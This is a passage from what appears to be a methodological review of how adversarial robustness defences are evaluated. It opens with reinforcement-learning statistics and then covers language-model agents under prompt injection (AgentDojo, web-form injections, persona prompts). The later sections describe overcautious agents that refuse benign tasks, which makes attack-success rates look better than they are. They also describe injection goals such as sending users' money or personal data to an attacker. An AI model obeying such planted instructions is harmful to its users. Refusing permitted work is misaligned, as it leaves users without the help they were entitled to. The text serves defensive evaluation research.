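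|---|---|
| Mean of the ten percentages | 28.2% |
| Mean without drawer-close | 20.6% |
| Ratio of the summed rewards | 20.9% |
| Median task | 12.8% |

The two large percentages are partly due to their small denominators, SA-PPO's rewards of 2,156 and 2,017 points on those tasks. The ratio of summed rewards, 42,442 to 35,096, reduces this effect by weighting each task in proportion to SA-PPO's reward on it.

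These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. The median describes the middle of the ten tasks, and the ratio of sums compares total reward if each task comes up equally often. The mean of percentages also depends on which method is the base. With TDRT as the base, SA-PPO earns 18.1 per cent less on average. If TDRT's gain over SA-PPO were 28.2 per cent on every task, SA-PPO would earn 22.0 per cent less.

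The comparison is more stable when both defences are measured against the naive agent. SA-PPO keeps 77 per cent of the naive agent's clean reward and TDRT keeps about 93 per cent, whether one sums the rewards first or averages the ten shares. These figures also show directly how much reward an owner loses by using each defence.

Averaging does not make a comparison fair when the agents have different levels of protection. The largest gain comes from the drawer-close task, where SA-PPO stopped the attack and TDRT did not.

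### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less affected by extreme results than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to nine training runs per method, dropping the two best and two worst and averaging the middle five. For the ten percentages above, the middle six average 16.0 per cent.

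Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times each on Atari 100k, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much summary scores varied. Median scores across games remained uncertain even with 50 runs, while interquartile means had much narrower confidence intervals. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one method, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of that method's lead over a competitor.

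A bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty in an average without assuming a normal distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) describes one for 56 tasks with three runs each. For every task, the researchers draw three of its runs at random, with replacement, and then average all 168 results. They repeat this 50,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of these averages. Drawing separately within each task, called stratification, keeps every task equally represented.

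A bootstrap should resample training runs and episodes separately. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first draws training runs, then draws test results within each chosen run. Treating all test results as independent would make the interval too narrow, because results from the same run share one trained network. Even the two-step method is approximate with only three runs, because one resample in nine contains the same run three times. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

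To compare two methods, an evaluator should calculate an interval for their difference, because the methods' individual intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods by counting how often a competitor matches or beats the best method across the resamples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that large tables of results need a correction for multiple comparisons. Six defences on ten tasks give 60 comparisons with the naive agent. If no defence had any effect, about three of these would still look significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

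### How many runs are enough

The textbook calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". The number of runs needed depends on the difference to be detected, Δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

runs. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) works this out for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99.

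On Ant, SA-PPO earned 112 points more than TDRT under attack. If attacked reward varies by 500 points between agents, confirming that difference would take about 313 agents per method, each with its own adversaries. TDRT earned 2,356 points more than the naive agent under attack, and a handful of runs would be enough to confirm that difference. It is therefore much easier for a small study to show that a defence works than to rank two good defences.

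*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports results from 20 runs on each of eight tasks. The half-width of the 95 per cent interval averaged about 90 per cent of the mean score with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten runs it was about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest. A narrow interval from a few runs can mislead, because the runs may agree by luck. For example, if a fifth of all runs fail, three runs will all succeed about half the time.

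### Clean and attacked reward from the same run

Clean and attacked reward belong together because they come from the same agent. The next table shows eight invented training runs of one defence.

| Run | Clean reward | Attacked reward | Own-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 | 2,100 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 3,300 | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 3,450 | 2,200 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 400 | 3,200 |
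| 6 | 3,350 | 2,000 | 1,350 |
| 7 | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |
| 8 | 3,500 | 2,400 | 1,100 |

The interquartile mean is 3,425 for clean reward and 2,050 for attacked reward, a difference of 1,375. The interquartile mean of the eight losses is 1,275. The two figures differ because trimming each column separately removes different runs. Run 5, for example, is among the best in clean reward and the worst in attacked reward. An evaluator should calculate each run's loss before summarising. With ordinary means, the result is 1,388 in either order.

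A bootstrap should also keep the pairs intact. The evaluator draws eight runs with replacement, keeping each run's clean reward, attacked reward, floor and adversary-task reward together. The evaluator then does the same for the naive agent and computes the clean loss, the attacked gain and the break-even share. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval for each. In some resamples the defended agent may do better both with and without an attack, so no break-even share exists. The evaluator should report how often this happens.

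Naive and defended runs can also be paired by random seed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs each method from the same 50 seeds and averages the 50 differences. Pairing narrows the confidence interval only if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other. An adversary quickly changes what the agent experiences in training, so the benefit may be small here.

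If each training run gets its own search for adversaries, the spread between runs includes randomness from the search. An evaluator can measure that randomness separately by repeating the whole search against one agent with several seeds.

### The lower tail

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) favours the interquartile mean because a few atypical results cannot dominate it. When evaluating a defence, however, those results may matter most. In the invented example, the interquartile mean of attacked reward excludes runs 5 and 7, whose agents earn 400 and 900. These two runs are the worst quarter, and their average of 650 is less than a third of the interquartile mean.

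The Meta-World results show the same problem across tasks. The table gives the highest return under any attack as a share of the target reward, so lower values are better for the defender. The floor is not subtracted because it is unpublished.

| Summary of ten tasks | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Mean of the two worst tasks | 0.40 | 0.95 |

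The interquartile mean makes the two defences look similar because it leaves out drawer-close and handle-press-side, the two tasks on which an adversary gained almost full control of the TDRT agent.

A performance profile keeps these failures visible by showing, for each reward level, the share of runs that earn more than that level. In the invented example, 75 per cent of the runs earn more than 1,000 under attack. As *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) explains, one method dominates another if its profile is higher at every level. If the profiles cross, the choice depends on the lowest reward the owner can accept.

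The share of acceptable runs needs a confidence interval too. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. If all 50 runs succeed, the interval is 92.9 to 100 per cent. The same formula gives 57 to 100 per cent for five successes in five runs, so five good agents are weak evidence that a defence rarely fails.

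Bootstrapping does not give a valid confidence interval for the worst adversary's result. If an evaluator resamples 100 attack results with replacement and takes the minimum each time, about 63 per cent of the resamples will contain the original lowest result, and none can contain a lower one. The interval therefore stops at the strongest attack already found, even if another adversary could do more damage.

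## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model that uses tools is also a policy. Its observations are the user's request and whatever its tools return, such as emails or web pages, and its actions are messages and tool calls. In a prompt injection attack, the adversary plants instructions in text that the agent will read. This changes the environment itself, whereas a false sensor reading changes only the agent's view of it. The adversary's decision problem still has the same form, but the adversary chooses texts instead of false states, and the state includes everything the agent has read so far.

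### AgentDojo's three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test environment for such attacks. It simulates an office workspace, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with every injection task in the same simulated setting gives 629 security cases. Short programs check the final state of the environment to determine whether each task succeeded, because a language model acting as judge might obey the injection itself.

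| AgentDojo measure | Definition | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks solved without an attack | Clean reward |
| Utility under attack | Share of security cases where the agent solves the user task without adversarial side effects | Attacked reward |
| Targeted attack success rate | Share of security cases where the agent carries out the attacker's goal | Adversary-task reward |

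The second match is inexact because AgentDojo counts a case as a failure if the agent pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker, even though the user's task is done. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scores the user's task independently of security, so it could count the same case as a success.

Subtracting utility under attack from benign utility can also show a loss that the attacks did not cause, because the two averages weight tasks differently. Banking accounts for 16 of the 97 user tasks but 144 of the 629 security cases. Suppose an agent solves 40 per cent of the banking tasks and 80 per cent of the others, and the attacks have no effect. Its benign utility is 73.4 per cent and its utility under attack is 70.8 per cent. Weighting each user task equally in both averages removes this difference.

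None of the three measures is a floor. The floor is close to zero if the attacker wants money sent to a particular account, but not if the attacker wants the agent to recommend a hotel it might have chosen anyway. AgentDojo does provide a counterpart to target reward, since it can run each injection task alone, as if the user had asked for it (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

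This ceiling matters when the agents differ in ability. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection worked. Suppose one model completes the attacker's tasks 30 per cent of the time when asked directly and 15 per cent of the time under attack, while another completes them 90 and 30 per cent of the time. The second model's attack success rate is twice as high, but with a floor of zero its normalised gain is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the first. A model may also refuse a harmful task when asked directly, so the ceiling does not measure ability alone.

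### Yes-or-no results and no epsilon

A yes-or-no check gives no partial credit. One AgentDojo injection task requires the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to send out the user's personal information. GPT-4o never did both in the 2024 tests, although it often did one.

Small differences in benign utility may come down to a single task. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports a benign utility of 92.78 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B with a trained defence and 93.81 per cent without it, a difference between solving 90 and 91 of 97 tasks. There are 629 security cases, but many share a user task, so they provide less information than 629 independent tests would.

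Text also has no natural epsilon, because changing one word can reverse an instruction while adding a long paragraph may have no effect. Debenedetti and colleagues left limits on the length and format of injections to future work, but an evaluator can fix the number of injections, their maximum length, the places where they may appear and the number of attempts. The share of the text that the attacker controls probably matters too. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 92 per cent of cases in the messaging environment, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. Comparing results under two sets of limits can expose a weak search, as comparing perturbation budgets does, provided the looser set permits everything that the tighter one does.

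AgentDojo can represent an attacker with several methods by counting a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in a collection works. This is like choosing the best attack, but the choice is made separately for each case, so more lucky successes are counted. If each of four attacks succeeded by chance in 5 per cent of cases, independently of the others, at least one would succeed in 19 per cent. Repeating the successful attacks on fresh runs removes this bias, as it does for the lowest of many average rewards.

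### An agent that refuses everything

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so this rate alone does not show whether a defended agent is still useful. *CT0* (2026) tested guards that screen an agent's work on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with two attacks on each. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but it also reduced completed benign tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. With another, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 benign tasks. A third, which used fixed text patterns, stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attacked cases, compared with 42 without a guard.

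Combining measures does not necessarily solve the problem. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds utility under attack to 100 minus the attack success rate. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 100, and the undefended Llama-3.1-8B scores only about 102 in both the banking and the messaging environment. The score also omits benign utility. In the messaging environment, the defence raises the score from 101.90 to 128.57 while benign utility falls from 52.38 to 33.33 per cent (from 11 to 7 of 21 tasks).

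The break-even formula includes the missing measure. The clean loss in that environment is 19.05 points, the attacked gain is 2.86 points, and the attack success rate falls from 23.81 per cent to zero. If the owner would give up h completed user tasks to prevent one successful injection, the defence breaks even when attacks affect a share of sessions equal to

19.05 / (19.05 + 2.86 + 23.81h).

This share is 87 per cent at h = 0, 42 per cent at h = 1 and 7 per cent at h = 10. These figures are rough because the clean loss is based on only 21 user tasks.

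It helps to record why a task failed. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) sorts failed trials into refusals, very short replies and genuine errors. An agent built on the model Haiku failed 10 times without a defence, all through genuine errors. With a separate safety classifier, it failed 20 times, and 90 per cent of those failures were refusals. Undefended agents can also refuse too much. For an agent built on Llama, 87 per cent of the 45 failures were refusals.

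### A web agent trained against adaptive injections

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language-model agent with 4 billion parameters to fill in web forms. A second model, the world model, predicts the page that follows each action, and a third judges whether the agent completed the task. Training has two stages of three rounds each. The first stage has no attacks, and a curriculum model learns to write tasks that the agent solves about half the time. In the second stage, an adversary learns to insert one instruction into a page. The adversary is rewarded only when the agent succeeds without the injection and fails with it, so it gets no reward for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

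The table gives the percentage of 150 test tasks completed. The learned adversaries come from the three rounds of the second stage. Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, was not used in training.

| Agent | Clean | Learned adversaries | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.89 | 48.07 | 23.00 |
| After the curriculum stage | 79.33 | 54.34 | – |
| After one adversarial round | 77.33 | 53.70 | 29.67 |
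| After three adversarial rounds | 81.33 | 57.48 | 30.72 |
| Three adversarial rounds, no curriculum stage | 76.67 | 57.04 | – |

From start to finish, the agent gained 6.44 points in clean evaluation and 9.41 points under the learned adversaries. It improved on both, so there is no break-even share to calculate. Both results fell after the first adversarial round and rose again in later rounds, but each drop is less than twice its standard error across repeated evaluations, so it could be noise.

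The base model alone is a poor baseline for measuring what adversarial training added. Of the 9.41 points gained under attack, 6.27 came from the curriculum stage, before the agent was exposed to any injections. Adversarial rounds without that stage gained 8.97 points. The two stages' separate gains add up to more than 15 points, well above the 9.41 gained with both, so they must overlap. Hashmi and colleagues note that they did not match compute between the full method and the version without a curriculum stage, so the comparison is between two whole training procedures.

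The test with Kimi-K3 is the better check on whether the robustness extends beyond the adversaries used in training. Like the learned adversaries, Kimi-K3 sees the page and the agent's next action, and may inject only once, at any of up to eleven opportunities. Completion under this attacker rose by 7.72 points, also reported as a relative gain of 33.6 per cent. But the own-task loss fell only from 51.89 to 50.61 points, because clean completion rose almost as much. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the curriculum-only agent against Kimi-K3. Most of the gain was already present after the first adversarial round, so it may have come from the curriculum.

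Kimi-K3 adapts its injections to each agent's behaviour, so the agents face the same attacker but receive different injections. That suits a worst-case test, but it makes the difference between agents harder to explain. The text Kimi-K3 requested appeared on the page in 72.3 per cent of runs with the base model and in 80.9 per cent with the final agent. Testing each agent on the injections written for the other would show whether the final agent resists the same text better or only received different text. The study also lacks an adversary trained against the finished agent, and neither test replaces one.

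Hashmi and colleagues report only task completion, not adversary-task reward. Counting how often the agent pressed the two forbidden buttons in the forms would have given a rough measure of it. The paper's "±" values show variation only across repeated runs of one trained agent, with two runs for Kimi-K3 and three otherwise.

The completion rates also depend on the simulation. In a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form, the base model succeeded in 25.56 per cent of clean runs and the curriculum-only agent in 44.44 per cent. The curriculum therefore improved completion in the browser too, but the rates were far below those in the world model. The researchers have not tested the adversarially trained agents in a browser.

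### Random reward as a control

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) reports tests of models whose training rewarded moral behaviour. The attacks were persona prompts, which told the model to adopt a role that conflicted with that training. Singh trained Gemma-2-27B with PPO on a repeated game of cooperation, then tested it on 205 written scenarios with five attacks and five random seeds. Each choice has a harm score between 0 and 1, and lower is better. The last column shows an own-task loss, calculated as the average score under attack minus the score without an attack.

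| Reward in training | Personas in training | Harm score, no attack | Increase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random | No | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Random | Yes | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Moral actions | Yes | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Moral reasoning | Yes | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Comparing the first and last rows measures the combined effect of three changes: PPO updates, personas in a quarter of the training episodes, and a reward for moral reasoning. The random-reward agents make it possible to separate these effects. PPO updates alone changed almost nothing, and adding exposure to personas lowered the increase only from 0.177 to 0.168. Replacing the random reward with the reward for moral reasoning lowered it to 0.030. Shorter training does not explain why the random reward failed, because the random-reward agents trained for 127 episodes and the moral-reward agents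 for 95.

The main test did not include moral reward without exposure to personas. In an earlier test on 30 scenarios, that combination had an increase of 0.031, compared with 0.162 for the untrained model. Exposure may therefore add little once the reward is informative, but confirming this would require testing the combination on the larger set of scenarios.

Singh concludes that some moral structure in the reward is necessary, but the control supports only the weaker claim that the reward must be informative. The random reward has the same range as the reward for moral reasoning and is given just as often, but it gives the agent nothing consistent to learn. An informative reward for something else, such as clear writing, might also have made the agent more robust, and Singh acknowledges that a structured non-moral control is missing. The random reward matches the reward for moral actions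 even less well, since that reward was positive in only 10 of 3,040 training runs of the game.

Averaging over the attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is against the worst of them. The reward for moral reasoning cut the average increase by a factor of 5.8. The most damaging attack asks the model to play a named fictional character that did not appear in training. Under that attack, the increase fell only from 0.220 to 0.122, a factor of 1.8.

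The controls also help explain a loss of clean performance on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. Without an attack, accuracy was 78.0 per cent for the untrained model, about the same for both random-reward agents, and 67.9 per cent for the agent rewarded for moral reasoning. The loss therefore came with the informative reward, not with PPO updates or exposure. The defended agent was also less accurate than the untrained model under each of the five attacks. With or without an attack, the defence improves performance on the scenarios but reduces it on ETHICS, so whether it seems worthwhile depends on the task chosen.

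Singh describes the five seeds as training seeds, but the untrained model also has results from five seeds, so some of them must vary only the evaluation. The trained agents' seeds may also vary only the evaluation, in which case the narrow intervals provide little evidence about whether a new training run would succeed.

### What AgentSafeEvo and other recent studies report

In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B against an attacker that learned alongside it. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 22.20 to 6.18 per cent and utility under attack rose from 53.64 to 66.52 per cent. They do not report benign utility on AgentDojo, so the own-task loss is unknown. Results on other benchmarks suggest that the agent became better at using tools in general. For example, its accuracy on ToolHop, which requires several dependent tool calls, rose from 21.84 to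 48.04 per cent. Part of the gain in utility under attack may therefore come from better tool use rather than from resistance to attacks.

The study includes a useful control, an agent trained against an attacker that stopped learning before the agent's training began. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against this control was 6.71 per cent, almost as low as against the full method. The gap was much larger on another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, where the rate was 31.01 per cent for the control and 17.84 per cent for the full method. The AgentDojo results alone would have shown little benefit from letting the attacker keep learning.

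During training, the agent receives +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. It scores 0 if it refuses a mixed request altogether, or if it completes the legitimate part but also obeys the attacker. It scores 2 only if it avoids the harm and completes the legitimate part. In an ablation, applying the task weights only to the attacker's updates gave a lower attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench than the full method (14.13 against 17.84 per cent), but also lower accuracy on household tasks (29.05 against 43.72 per cent). Choosing between the two versions by attack success alone would have selected the less capable agent.

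Wang and colleagues also tested attackers from several stages of training against agents from several stages. The final attacker succeeded in 92.59 per cent of cases against the original model and 49.82 per cent against the final agent. These cases differ from AgentDojo's, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 6.18 per cent measured there, but they are a reason not to treat 6.18 per cent as a worst case.

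Some newer evaluations report more of the measures. *RAISED* (2026) reports benign utility, utility under attack and attack success, and separately tests tool use without attacks. *PIPETTE* adds attacks that adapt over repeated attempts. With the defence, Qwen3.6-27B completed only one fewer benign task, but utility under these attacks fell from 97.5 per cent to 87.5 or 90 per cent, depending on the attack. A competing defence kept more utility but let more attacks succeed, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a successful injection does.
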